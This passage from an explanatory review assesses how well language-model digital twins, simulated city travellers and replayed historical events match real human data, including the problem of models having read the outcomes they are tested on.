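Peng and colleagues point out that Toubia and colleagues did not compare the twins with agents given only demographic facts, so we cannot tell how much the other answers contributed to the 72%. The twins also reproduced only about half of the experimental effects found among the participants, even though the model's training data probably described many of those experiments.

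### New questions for the same people

Peng and colleagues tried to address these problems with new studies. Their team of 23 researchers, from Columbia University and elsewhere, designed 19 studies on subjects such as hiring by algorithm, sharing misinformation, privacy and luxury goods. They registered their plans in advance and named 164 outcomes to compare. Between April and June 2025, 1,784 of the people in Twin-2K-500 took part in one or more of the studies. Each person's twin then filled in the same randomly assigned version of the questionnaire. The twins ran on GPT-4.1, with all of the person's earlier answers in the prompt. The results appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026.

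| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Twins built from more than two hours of questions per person were 0.002 more accurate than twins built from a few demographic facts, a difference that chance could easily explain. The correlation improved more, but it was still low. (The correlation without any personal information is not zero because participants saw different versions of some questions.) If both sets of answers follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.2 means that when two people are compared, the one whose twin gives the higher answer also gives the higher answer about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

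Digital twins' answers are related to those of the people they copy, with a positive correlation for 157 of the 164 outcomes. The correlation was stronger on questions about cognitive ability and people's interactions with technology, and weaker on politics and on subjects where people want to look good.

### As good as ten people?

The twins' average answer differed from the human average by 0.352 standard deviations on a typical outcome. On a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, this would be about 18 percentage points. Peng and colleagues say this is roughly the error of a survey of ten people.

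The comparison uses the standard formula for the mean squared error of the average of n randomly chosen people, σ²/n, where σ is the standard deviation of the answers. Setting this equal to (0.352σ)² gives about eight people, which the researchers rounded to ten. Even eight is slightly generous, because 0.352 is an average absolute gap, and the average absolute gap for a random sample is only about 0.8σ/√n. By that formula, a survey with an average gap of 0.352 standard deviations would have about five people.

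As with synthetic polls, adding more twins would not reduce this error. The figure is also an average over very different outcomes. For 59 of the 164, the difference between the twins' average and the human average was not statistically significant after a strict correction for the number of tests.

Without human answers, it is hard to know which outcomes the twins predict accurately. In one study, 68 people, mostly scholars and managers, saw the control group's results from five experiments and predicted the treatment groups' results. The effects measured in human participants fell within the confidence intervals of these predictions in all five experiments, while the twins' effects fell outside them in three.

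### Five distortions

Peng and colleagues sort the twins' errors into five kinds, and Park and colleagues later tested their own agents for each of them.

Insufficient individuation means that twins stay too close to the answers the model gives without any information about the person. The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the twins' answers were on average 0.175 away from the model's generic answers and 0.252 away from the answers of the people they copied.

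Even an ideal twin can fail this comparison when answers are hard to predict. Suppose the best possible prediction of an answer would correlate with it at only 0.3. Such a prediction typically lies 0.3 standard deviations from the average answer and 0.95 from the person's own, so an ideal twin would be far closer to the generic answer. On more predictable questions, a good twin should pass. Park and colleagues' best agents did, matching the person on 73% of survey questions and the generic answer on 64%.

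Stereotyping means answering for a group instead of the individual. The twins' answers were 0.132 away from those of agents given only demographic facts, about half their distance from the real person's answers. In Park and colleagues' test, agents built from a short self-description also stereotyped, but agents built from both interviews and survey answers agreed slightly more often with the person than with a demographic agent.

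Peng and colleagues use the term representation bias for differences in accuracy between groups. For example, twins were more accurate for people with higher incomes and more education. Some of this difference may arise because some groups answer less consistently. Park and colleagues found that the groups whose answers were hardest to predict also changed their own answers most over two weeks.

The researchers classify consistent leanings in the twins' answers as ideological biases. Twins were more accepting of hiring by algorithm than the people they copied, so a company that tested such software on twins would probably overestimate how willingly applicants would accept it. Twins also gave a more favourable view of other people's fairness. Park and colleagues found hardly any lean towards either political party in their agents.

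The last distortion is hyper-rationality. People tend to keep a preselected option, which psychologists call the default effect. Twins did not show this effect in a new experiment but showed it strongly in a classic one, probably because the model's training data included descriptions of the classic experiment. That also casts doubt on the effects that the Twin-2K-500 twins reproduced.

Richer information did not make the agents less hyper-rational in Park and colleagues' games. In one game, each dollar a player paid into a common fund returned only 50 cents to that player. People contributed 74% of their money, while both the demographic agents and the best-informed agents contributed 56%.

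### Why the studies seem to disagree

The studies used different scales. Random guessing matches 35% of answers in Park and colleagues' test and scores 63% in Peng and colleagues', so 69% in the first is a better result than 75% in the second. Peng and colleagues also gave their demographic agents 14 facts, including income, education and religion, while Park and colleagues gave theirs five. The extra facts made it harder for Peng and colleagues' twins to beat the demographic agents, but are unlikely to explain the whole difference between Park and colleagues' gain of nine points and Peng and colleagues' gain of a fifth of a point.

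The correlations were also calculated differently. For individual answers, the main text of the 2024 version gave only correlations across questions, while the 0.197 is a correlation across people. The revision gives both kinds for the same agents.

| | Across questions, for one person | Across people, for one question |
|---|---|---|
| Personality: interview agents | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| Personality: people two weeks later | 0.95 | 0.86 |
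| Economic games: interview agents | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Economic games: people two weeks later | 0.90 | 0.44 |

The figures across people can fairly be compared with Peng and colleagues' 0.197. The interview agents did much better than that on personality and worse on the games.

How relevant the interviews were to the questions seems to explain this, since the agents and the people were the same in both tests. According to the same language model check, the transcripts contained or implied 53% of a person's answers on personality, but gave a basis for guessing their choices in the games in only about 5% of cases.

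The Columbia outcomes were more like the games. To see how much the 500 answers revealed about them, Peng and colleagues trained a conventional statistical model for each outcome on other participants' real answers to that question. Even when the model was trained on 650 participants, its predictions correlated with people's answers at less than 0.29. The twins, which saw no answers to the new questions, did about as well as that model did with 180 participants. So the twins' correlation of 0.20 is low in good part because the task is hard. Someone's personality scores and pricing decisions contain little information about whether they would share a particular news article, which limits how well even a better language model could predict it.

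For buyers, how closely the new questions resemble the data used to build the twins matters more than the average score. A company filling in missing answers to a grocery survey can expect results similar to Park and colleagues', while one that builds twins from a general questionnaire and then asks them about a new kind of product can expect results closer to Peng and colleagues'.

### Do newer models help?

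Moving from GPT-4o to Opus 5.5 improved the accuracy of Park and colleagues' agents on the General Social Survey by about four points. The gain was nearly the same for every kind of agent, including the demographic ones, so the advantage of having an interview stayed at about nine points. Interview agents gave the same answer on 96% of questions across two runs with Opus 5.5, compared with 79% with GPT-4o. After correction for this random variation, the two models were indistinguishable. The improvement therefore seems to come from more consistent answers rather than more information about each person.

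The more accurate model was steadier, but it was worse for polls and experiments in two respects. The spread of the demographic agents' answers fell from 94% of the human level to 70%, and that of the interview agents' answers fell from 93% to 84%. The interview agents also typically exaggerated experimental effects 5.2 times, up from 3.3 times.

Peng and colleagues also tried GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, a DeepSeek model, a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the Twin-2K-500 data, and Centaur, a model fine-tuned on the results of psychology experiments. None did better overall than GPT-4.1 at temperature zero, which reached a correlation of 0.232 and an accuracy of 0.752. Stronger models are available as of late 2026, and they may perform differently on the same questions.

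Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, reused the Twin-2K-500 tasks to test six models, including Google's Gemma 4 and DeepSeek's V4-Flash. Accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%, so the best model only matched the original twins. Correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, and on about half the tasks they were no higher than random answers would produce. Correlations across questions were much higher, as in the other studies.

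The models differed more in how many of the 16 experimental effects they reproduced. Gemma 4 reproduced five and V4-Flash eleven, while the two most accurate models, both from DeepSeek, reproduced seven each. A model's accuracy was therefore a poor predictor of whether its twins would show the same effects as people.

Many of the failures were cases of hyper-rationality. In one classic experiment, researchers mention a number before asking how many countries there are in Africa, and people's estimates drift towards that number. Twins running on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 Max correctly answered 54 in 99.95% of cases. In another experiment, about 45% of people typically refuse a vaccine that carries a small risk. Between 0.2% and 9.4% of twins refused it, depending on which of five models they ran on, so a health department relying on them would underestimate vaccine hesitancy.

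### Does a twin's personality score mean the same as a person's?

A personality questionnaire measures a trait by combining the answers to several questions. This works because the answers are correlated. For example, people who describe themselves as talkative also tend to describe themselves as outgoing, so both questions can count towards extraversion. Before psychologists compare the scores of two groups, they check that the questions sort into the same traits in both (configural invariance) and that each question is related to its trait equally strongly in both (metric invariance). If the strength of these relationships differs, a one-point difference in the score does not mean the same thing in the two groups.

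Zhang and Ma applied these checks to the Big Five, the five broad traits used in most personality research, and varied how much each twin knew about its person. Answers from twins running on Gemma 4 grouped the questions into the expected five traits however much the twins knew. Answers from Qwen 3.5 Plus twins did so with only one set of inputs, and the other two models fell in between. No set of twins passed the stricter check. For more than half of the questions, the link between question and trait differed in strength between twins and people, and it was often stronger among twins. These differences were most common in neuroticism and openness.

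Twins' answers seem to be too consistent. A person may call themselves anxious and also say that they stay calm under pressure, while a twin that calls itself anxious tends to give anxious answers throughout. Park and colleagues found the same pattern using a standard measure of how well answers to questions about one trait agree, which has a maximum of 1. Their agents built from interviews or survey answers scored 0.90 to 0.92, and the participants scored 0.84. They attribute the difference to the agents' steadier answers and do not count it as a distortion.

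The agents' errors on attitudes are harder to excuse. Even when the agents were given both interviews and survey answers, the correlations between pairs of survey questions were 1.74 times as strong among the agents as among the people. The average correlation between an attitude and political ideology was 0.38 among the agents and 0.26 among the people. A campaign that used such agents would overestimate how closely voters' views on guns or school prayer follow their ideology.

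Zhang and Ma repeated the personality test on a second dataset. Even the humans' answers in that dataset did not sort cleanly into the five traits, so the twins' failures there are weaker evidence against them. In both datasets, twins that received only the answers most relevant to personality did nearly as well as those that received everything, while twins with only demographic facts did much worse. A short questionnaire on the right subject is therefore likely to produce better twins than a long one on other subjects.

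## Do language model travellers move as real residents do?

Researchers check a digital twin mainly against what its person says, but they can check a simulated resident against GPS and phone records of where and when real people travelled. In the most thorough check so far, language model agents did roughly the right kinds of activities but travelled the wrong distances, often at the wrong times of day. Tests of other systems have found closer agreement, but those tests were easier to pass than they look. In some, the simulation already contained part of the data it was compared with, and others made no comparison with real travellers.

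### Simulated residents of Paris and Shanghai

Santos and colleagues, who drew the two samples of Shanghai phone users described earlier, tested two simulators, AgentSociety and CitySim. In both, each agent has a job, an income and needs such as food and rest, and a language model plans its day. To choose a destination in AgentSociety, the model names a kind of place and how far the agent will look. A formula then draws a place with a probability proportional to

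ρ / d²,

where d is the distance to the place and ρ is the density of places at that distance. If the density is the same, a café 2 km away is a quarter as likely as one 1 km away. *CitySim* (2025) extends AgentSociety with personalities, long-term goals and memories of places, and the language model has more influence on the destination.

Santos and colleagues simulated 504 residents of the Paris region for seven days and 500 residents of Shanghai for ten, three times with each simulator. Each agent started with the home and workplace of a real person, and the researchers compared the agents' movements with those people's. The Parisians had carried GPS recorders and confirmed the purpose of their trips. The Shanghai data were hourly phone locations. The table shows the Wasserstein distance between simulated and real people for four quantities. (Range is the typical distance between the places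 a person visits and the centre of those places.)

| | Paris: AgentSociety | Paris: CitySim | Shanghai: AgentSociety | Shanghai: CitySim | Shanghai: second sample of real people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trip length (km) | 14.8 | 7.5 | 8.7 | 4.0 | 0.48 |
| Range (km) | 7.3 | 3.5 | 4.3 | 4.9 | 1.0 |
| Trip duration (minutes) | 24.4 | 24.3 | 9.3 | 19.3 | 0.3 |
| Time spent at one place (hours) | 4.0 | 30.2 | 4.8 | 36.4 | 0.3 |

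In Shanghai, the lengths of AgentSociety's trips would have to change by 8.7 km on average to match those of real trips. That is 18 times the difference between two samples of real people. CitySim's error was less than half as large, but its agents spent far too long at home, which explains the very large errors in the last row. CitySim's Paris figure of 30.2 hours is an average of runs that differed widely.

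Both simulators did reproduce the general pattern of human travel, with many short trips and few long ones. Researchers often describe this pattern with the formula

P(r) ∝ (r + 1.5)^(−1.75) × exp(−r / 400),

where r is the trip length in kilometres. It makes a 1 km trip about 15 times as common as a 10 km one. A simulation can have a curve of this shape and still send people several kilometres too far, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the simulation is accurate.

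The timing was also poor. In Paris, AgentSociety's agents mostly visited the right areas, but the busiest time in an area was often wrong by 3 to 12 hours, where 12 is the largest possible error. A transport operator could have used the simulation as a rough guide to where people go, but would have run extra trains at the wrong time.

The agents' days were also simpler than real people's, and too often consisted of moving back and forth between two places, such as home and work. In Shanghai, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between real and simulated daily patterns was 0.061 for AgentSociety and 0.330 for CitySim, compared with 0.0045 between the two real samples. In Paris, AgentSociety got the overall shares of activities nearly right, with a divergence of 0.030, but was further off on the order of activities, at 0.113.

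### Whose fault are the errors?

Many of the errors came from the software around the language model. AgentSociety could send a hungry agent to any place on the map, including distant places that had nothing to do with food. On the map of Paris, 57% of the 223,149 places were benches, bicycle parking, waste baskets, recycling points or post boxes. The original software could also fall back on a fixed duration for car journeys.

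CitySim is not public, so Santos and colleagues rebuilt it from its published description. They acknowledge that their version may behave differently from the original. They also corrected the fault that sent hungry agents to unsuitable places. CitySim's better trip lengths therefore come partly from this correction and are not clear evidence that agents with goals and personalities travel more realistically. The goals sometimes led agents to look for places as specific as birdwatching sites when a park would have been enough, or to search repeatedly for places that did not exist on the map.

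The language model was Qwen-2.5-32B, an open model that AgentSociety recommends. It dates from 2024, so it is old by the end of 2026. A newer model might plan more sensible days, but the map would still be full of benches, so it may not remove most of the error. Testing one is slow and expensive. Each run took about three days, and Santos and colleagues estimate that a run would cost $130 to $207 with GPT-4o mini, the small model that CitySim originally used.

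Santos and colleagues also ran the simulators with default settings, without calibrating them. Transport modellers would not publish a forecast from an uncalibrated model. Calibration brought CityReal, CitySim's successor, close to its targets for time use and means of transport in Tokyo. The test was easy in other ways, because the agents already knew where their real counterparts lived and worked, and the researchers kept only people with a regular workplace, who are easier to imitate than people with irregular lives.

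### Reading the trip tables

For the Paris and Shanghai trip tables, neither simulator scored above 0.27 on the common part of commuters, which is 1 when two tables are identical. These scores are less bad than they look, because the two samples of real people in Shanghai also scored low. As explained earlier, two groups of 500 people share few trips.

| Shanghai | AgentSociety | CitySim | Second sample of real people |
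|---|---|---|---|
| Large cells (about 5 km²) | 0.135 | 0.054 | 0.297 |
| Medium cells (about 0.7 km²) | 0.046 | 0.042 | 0.092 |
| Small cells (about 0.1 km²) | 0.010 | 0.011 | 0.045 |

AgentSociety's 0.046 on medium cells is thus about half the score of a second sample of real people. A simulation could score higher than that second sample, because the agents started with the first sample's own homes and workplaces, whereas people in the second sample live and work at different addresses. A program that only sent each agent to work and back would probably share many trips with the first sample. A good simulation should therefore beat the second sample easily, but both simulators fell well short of it.

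CitySim scored 0.270 on the large cells in Paris. It is unclear whether this score is good or poor, because too few suitable people remained in the Paris data to draw a second sample for comparison.

### CityBehavEx: a smaller role for the language model

*CityBehavEx*, released by the same three researchers in July 2026, describes a simulator in which the language model writes a pool of possible day plans in advance but no longer decides each agent's movements. The model also scores how well a plan suits a person in 1,000 examples. The researchers use these examples to train a much smaller model, which scores all other combinations of person and plan. Established formulas from mobility research then choose each agent's plan and destinations.

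The rule for choosing a plan combines habit with suitability. With s for a plan's suitability score and T and α for adjustable constants, the plan's weight is

- n × exp(s / T) if the agent has used it on n earlier days, and
- α × exp(s / T) if the agent has never used it.

Suppose four plans suit an agent equally well and α is 0.5. If the agent has used an office day three times, a gym day once and the other two never, the weights are 3, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The agent then chooses the office day with probability 60%, the gym day with 20%, and each of the unused plans with 10%.

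CityBehavEx came much closer to the real data. In Shanghai, its error was 2.0 km in trip length and 5.0 minutes in trip duration. Simulating 500 agents for a week took about two and a half minutes, compared with more than three days for AgentSociety or CitySim.

However, the researchers estimated the distribution of distances between home and work from the same datasets they used for the comparison. Commutes make up much of most people's travel, so the agents' trip lengths match the data partly because the commuting distances came from it. When the researchers removed the module that creates the agents' profiles, including their homes and workplaces, the error in Shanghai rose from 1.9 km to 21.3 km. The comparison is therefore a better test of when agents travel, which commuting distances do not determine, and of the formulas for other destinations.

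In the larger runs, the researchers split the real people into two halves and compared the simulation with one of them. With 29,251 people in each half in Shanghai, the difference in trip length between the halves rounded to zero, while the simulation's error stayed at 1.9 km, so the error is not due to chance. It reached 4.3 km in data from Nagoya, Japan, and 7.0 km for a separate group there whose 75 days of data included 15 days of a disaster.

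The agents also did poorly on behaviour that the commuting data do not determine. In Paris, they used cars for 58% of trips, compared with 37% among real residents. They also tended to choose suitable kinds of places but in the wrong neighbourhoods. A planner could use CityBehavEx to study how long people spend away from home, but should be wary of using it to decide where to put a bus route.

### Berlin: the right shares, the wrong trips

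*GTA* (Lämmer, Colley and Ebel, 2026) uses a language model to choose how simulated residents travel. Its system, Generative Traffic Agents, draws the residents from a national travel survey, *Mobility in Germany 2017*. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, writes a description of each resident and a plan for the day. The program sends the resident to the nearest suitable building for each activity. A traffic simulator calculates how long the trip takes by each means of transport, and the language model chooses which to use.

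The shares of walking, cycling, public transport and driving among 35,769 agents, about 1% of Berlin's population, had a root mean square error of 4.1 percentage points against the survey. The agents drove too little and cycled too much, but every share was within 7 points of the survey's. The agents' age, income and occupation came from the survey, but the language model turned these into choices, so the shares do test the model. The result is fragile, because replacing Llama with Qwen2.5-7B raised the error to 11.9 points.

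The trips were less realistic. Lämmer and colleagues calibrated trip lengths by testing several rules for choosing destinations and keeping the nearest-building rule, which best fitted the observed lengths. Even so, only 2.9% of simulated trips were shorter than half a kilometre, compared with 12.0% in the survey.

As a baseline, the researchers treated the survey results for each of the other 15 German states as a prediction for Berlin. Only Hamburg's transport shares were closer to Berlin's than the simulation's were. But for trip length and duration, all 15 states were closer than the simulation, including Saarland, whose transport shares were least like Berlin's.

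Agents can reproduce the overall share of trips made by each means of transport while getting individuals' choices wrong. Alsaleh and Farooq, in *Generative AI Agents for Travel Behaviour*, tested this with 159 people who were due to move into a new development in Mississauga, near Toronto. They gave seven open models each person's characteristics and asked how that person would make a particular trip. The best models came fairly close to the overall shares, with a normalised error of about 0.1. But the model that best predicted individual choices, Llama 3.3 70B, matched only 42% of them. Random guessing among the four means of transport actually available would have matched 25%. The people had not yet moved in and were only saying what they would do, so even a perfect score would not show that the agents predict actual travel.

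### Commuters who exist only in theory

Some researchers compare their agents with transport theory. *LLM-ABM for Transportation* (Liu, Yang and Yin, 2025) gave 40 agents a single road to work, which takes 30 minutes without traffic. A bottleneck lets through one car a minute, and work starts at 9:00. The penalties for a minute of early arrival, travel and late arrival are in the ratio 1:3:10.

In theory, traffic settles when no driver can reduce their total penalty for queuing and for arriving early or late by leaving at a different time. The first and last drivers meet no queue, so their penalties are equal only if the first is early by ten times as many minutes as the last is late. Forty cars need 40 minutes to pass the bottleneck, so the first driver arrives about 36 minutes early, at 8:24, and the last about 4 minutes late, at 9:04, with one arrival a minute in between.

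After 40 simulated days, the agents' arrivals were spread fairly evenly between 8:30 and 9:07, which Liu and colleagues consider very close to the theory. But the bottleneck would produce an even spread whenever there is a queue, so even if all 40 agents left home at the same moment, they would arrive one minute apart.

The departure times are a better test because they depend on what the agents decide. By the same theory, about a quarter of drivers should leave before 8:00 and about 56% between 8:00 and 8:15. The agents had learned to leave earlier, but in the last ten days 97% of their departures were between 8:00 and 8:15, and only 1% were before 8:00. About 16% of arrivals were late, compared with 9% in theory.

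The second experiment worked better. One road takes 20 minutes plus 3 for every driver on it, and the other takes 40 minutes plus 1 for every driver. With 15 drivers on the first road and 25 on the second, both take 65 minutes and nobody gains by switching. On the first day all 40 agents chose the first road, which made the journey 140 minutes long, but after six days of adjustment they reached exactly this split.

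Liu and colleagues want language model agents to replace equations that assume rational travellers, but their benchmark comes from such equations, so even a perfect match would be awkward evidence for their approach. They also wrote prompts that steer the agents away from known problems. For example, they instructed the agents to consider that other drivers were adjusting too, because without this the agents kept leaving earlier and earlier. The experiments show that agents can find a sensible arrangement under guidance, but traffic data is needed to test whether real commuters would arrive at it, and how quickly.

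*GATSim* (Liu, Li and Ma, 2025) simulated 70 agents on an invented network of 13 places. Five people played the roles of agents in 50 situations, such as a delayed metro train, and wrote down what they would do next. OpenAI's o1 model compared their responses with the agents' and judged the agents more realistic in 23 cases and the people in 20, with seven ties. This difference could easily be chance. The people were imagining somebody else's life, and using one language model to judge another is the circular reasoning that Larooij and Törnberg criticised. The agents' rush hour moved earlier over three simulated days as they learned about congestion, which is plausible, but there is no real city to compare it with.

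### Bus passengers near Beijing

A comparison with real records can also test the wrong part of a model. Li, Yang and Zhou (2025), in *Exploring Dissatisfaction in Bus Route Reduction through LLM-Calibrated Agent-Based Modeling*, simulated what would happen if Beijing's Huairou district cancelled bus routes. They had 72,750 smart-card records from 79 routes. Each simulated passenger accumulates dissatisfaction:

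D = β₁L + β₂T + β₃W + β₄C,

where L is the length of the ride, T is the number of transfers, W is the waiting time and C is the time spent in a crowd. GPT-4o chose the four weights for each of four groups. For example, the weight of waiting is 0.697 for elderly passengers and 0.327 for general passengers.

The simulated travel times and numbers of transfers resembled those in the smart-card records, although the simulation had somewhat too many long rides and transfers. Because the same records determined where and when the simulated passengers travelled, the comparison mainly tests whether the simulated buses run at realistic speeds and intervals. The cards do not record annoyance, so they cannot show whether elderly passengers find waiting twice as annoying as others do.

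Li and colleagues tested the weights by making one factor worse at a time and checking whether the groups reacted in the expected order. Three of the four tests passed. The crowding test failed, which the researchers attribute to the buses rarely being crowded. The expected order came from the weights themselves, so a pass shows only that the program applies the weights correctly. GPT-4o also had little freedom in choosing the weights, because the prompt asked for higher values for elderly and disabled passengers and included a sample answer. The sample gave the general group weights of 0.30 for travel time and 0.32 for waiting, and the final values were 0.307 and 0.327.

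The study's main finding, that dissatisfaction rises sharply after about 40 routes have closed, may well be right because it depends largely on how the routes connect. The finding that elderly and disabled passengers suffer first depends much more on weights that nobody has checked against passengers.

### Has anyone used held-out traffic counts?

As of early December 2026, no published simulation in which language models make the travellers' decisions appears to have been scored against held-out traffic counts, the standard check for an ordinary transport model. Researchers nevertheless often recommend their simulations to transport planners.

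Lämmer and colleagues come closest to testing this. They simulated traffic in Wedding, a district of Berlin, with 8,680 agents scaled up to the district's full population, and compared it with hourly counts at four stations that they had not used to fit the agents. But they normalised the counts to compare how traffic varied over the day, and gave no error score such as the GEH. The simulated morning peaks were later and sharper than the real ones, and there was almost no simulated traffic at night. The simulation also included only Wedding's residents, while the counters recorded everyone who drove past, so even a good model of those residents should produce less traffic than the counters recorded.

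Some systems in which the language model does not act as a traveller have scored better. *MobiFuse* (Ma, Liao and colleagues, 2025) used one to label places in Los Angeles, for example as a shop or a clinic, to infer what people in GPS records were doing. A separate model, trained on travel surveys, filled the gaps in those records. The simulated traffic on the I-405 motorway differed from the observed volumes by 5.85% on average. This is a good result for one motorway, where many of the same vehicles pass one detector after another, but it does not test whether language model agents choose realistic trips.

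The test is practical. *Data-driven regional traffic simulation from heterogeneous mobility sources* (2026) describes a model of Emilia-Romagna, Italy, that has no language model agents and generates about two million trips for a Monday. Its developers set the amount of travel using February 2020 counts from half of the road detectors, which leaves the other half for testing, and they also obtained counts from the summer of 2021. Berlin has suitable data too, as Ziemke and colleagues had counts from 346 stations there. A team with language model agents could adjust them to match the counts at half of those stations and report the GEH at the rest.

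## Can a language model be tested on the past when it may have read the outcome?

A language model's training text may include the election result or published survey that a researcher wants to use as the test. Researchers call this leakage. The term also covers closely related information, such as a poll from the same week, and answers that reach the model through the prompt. By contrast, a transport model used for a backcast to 2010 contains nothing about that year's traffic unless the modeller has put it there.

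Leakage makes a test on past events a poor measure of how well a model will predict future ones. Suppose a model recalls the winners of half the elections in a test and correctly predicts 60% of the others. It scores 80%, but its chance of predicting the next election correctly is 60%, which can't be worked out from the score alone.

Leakage usually makes a simulation look more accurate, so a bad result on old questions is still good evidence of a fault. The exceptions are questions that real people often can't answer. For example, nearly all the digital twins gave the correct number of African countries because the model had read the answer, which made them less like real people.

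### Asking for the answer directly

The most careful measurements come from finance, where researchers had been showing language models old headlines and asking whether a company's shares would rise. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, left out the headline. They gave Llama 3.3 70B, whose training data end in December 2023, only a company's name, its stock market symbol and a date. The model had to answer whether the price went up or down that day, or "unknown". Their measure of recall is

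recall = P(up) + P(down),

where each P is the probability that the model gives to that answer. A value near 1 means that the model commits itself with no information about the day's events.

On 28 July 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make drug ingredients, and its shares rose by as much as 318% the next day. Given only the company's name, its stock symbol and the date, the model put a probability of about 0.9999 on "up". A correct answer with the headline added is therefore almost no evidence that the model can forecast.

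Average recall was clearly above zero throughout the training period and fell almost to zero in 2024. When the model read a headline as one step more positive, the next day's return was 0.21% higher on average, and this difference was about a third larger where recall was one standard deviation higher. In 2024 recall made no significant difference. Leakage therefore made the forecasts look better than they were, although these figures do not show how much of the 0.21% would remain without it.

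The same check works for simulated voters. In *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026), GPT-4o simulated how members of a real survey panel voted in the 2021 Czech election, and the simulated result was about as accurate as the polling companies' late estimates. Since OpenAI trained the model well after the election, the researchers also asked it for the result without any personas. For published experiments, a researcher can give the model a paper's reference and main claim, but no data, and ask it to estimate the effect. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) flags a study as possibly contaminated if this estimate is within 0.05 standard deviations of the published effect.

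A clean result on such a check is weaker evidence than a positive one. As *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (2026) points out, when a question fails to bring out the information, that shows only that this wording did not work. For example, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, told personas that they had never heard of certain products and organisations. The personas never claimed to know an item when asked, in 96 questions on each of two models. They then rated real items and invented ones with similar names, such as psyllium husk (a fibre supplement) and "Psyllyer humb", on a scale from 1 to 7. Real items with a good record still scored 0.32 points higher than their invented counterparts.

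Among items with a bad record, real household chemicals scored 0.57 points below their invented counterparts, but real brands scored 0.63 points above theirs, perhaps because a familiar name is enough to raise a rating. Lee and colleagues had no human ratings to compare with, and the names themselves may account for part of the gaps. Even so, a company using agents to compare an established brand with a newcomer could mistake such a gap for customers' preferences.

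### Disguising the test

Researchers also change names, dates or wording so that a model won't recognise a past event, but this often fails because other clues remain. A camera company that receives a loan to make drugs during a pandemic is easy to identify without its name. Gao and colleagues describe earlier work in which models reproduced old economic figures almost exactly, even after researchers hid identifying details or told the models to use only information available at the time. According to *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026), telling a model to ignore everything after a certain date only partly works.

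Disguise can also remove information the model needs. *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026) cites research on financial text in which this loss often outweighed the bias the disguise removed. The problem is worse for opinion polls, because pollsters ask about a particular president of a particular country, and hiding the names changes the question.

Psychology experiments are easier to disguise. *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) describes two versions of each classic study, one reworded with the same names and quantities, and one that replaces names with general descriptions. The researchers also asked the models to identify the original study. How often a model recognised the studies did not predict how well it simulated the participants, which is some evidence that recognition alone does not produce a good score.

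The safest course is to write new questions, as the Columbia team did for its 19 studies of digital twins. Doing so is still rare. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites a review of 53 studies, only one of which compared models with people on new scenarios.

### Before and after the cutoff

Developers usually state a cutoff, the date at which a model's training text ends, so a researcher can test the model on later events. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1* (2026) uses only the American election of November 2024 because GPT-4.1's cutoff is June 2024.

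A researcher can also compare scores from before and after the training cutoff, but a drop may have more than one cause. The world may have become harder to predict, as *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* warns about financial markets. The cutoff date is known only from the developer's statement, and the training data covers the last few months before it thinly, because people go on writing about an event for years.

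One way to check whether a model is recalling outcomes is to put the same questions to models with different training cutoffs. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) does this for forecasts of whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed. Of 136 trials, 93 ended when Claude could have read the outcome but GPT-5.5 could not, and 43 ended after both models' cutoffs. If memory explained Claude's lead, the lead should have been larger on the 93, but it was 0.010 there and 0.237 on the 43. The second figure is rough because there were so few trials. The study found direct signs of recall in another test, so it concludes only that recall does not explain the difference between the models.

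### Models trained only on old text

A more thorough solution is to train a model only on text written up to a chosen date. *DatedGPT* (2026) describes twelve models with yearly cutoffs from 2013 to 2024, each trained from scratch on about 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). In a test on share prices, models whose training text covered the forecast period had an advantage of 0.26 percentage points of return per standard deviation, which is a direct estimate of the effect of leakage.

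A synthetic poll could use the same design. A researcher could ask the 2015 and 2017 models how a set of personas would vote in November 2016 and compare the two errors. The difference would come partly from leakage and partly from the ten months or so of ordinary political news before the vote, so giving the 2015 model that news would make the comparison fairer.

The obstacle to using the DatedGPT models is their quality. They have 1.3 billion parameters, far fewer than the models companies use for personas, and a model that plays a person badly is a poor test of the method. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) describes a similar series, acknowledges that its models are weaker, and recommends comparing them with ordinary models of similar size to measure leakage.

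Larger models exist for the distant past. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) presents one with 7.24 billion parameters, trained only on text from 1913 or earlier. Its training data therefore contains nothing about the First World War, but the model does not represent the public of 1913. *Chronologic* (2026) stresses that written records are a biased sample of how people behaved, and *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns against treating such a model as a person drawn from a historical population. No opinion polls from 1913 exist to check the model against.

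### SocioVerse2: replaying known events

Several platforms now replay past events with language model agents. *SOCIOVERSE2* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a data service that limits a simulation of March 2021, for example, to the statistics and news public by then. The service keeps later facts out of the prompt, but it cannot remove what the model learned in training. Whether a replay is a real test therefore depends on whether the event came after the model's training cutoff.

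One replay covers Twitter users' reactions to MeToo, the overturning of *Roe v. Wade* and Black Lives Matter. For each movement, a language model played 300 influential users and simple rules governed 700 others, over 14 steps of 12 hours, with real news added. The agents took the same stance as the real user 90% to 97% of the time. But their average F1 score, which also reflects how well they match people with less common views, was only 0.34 to 0.37 out of 1. If 96.8% of users took one of three stances and every agent took that same stance, accuracy would be 0.968 and the average F1 about 0.33. The reported figures for MeToo are 0.968 and 0.340, so the agents probably did little more than give the most common stance.

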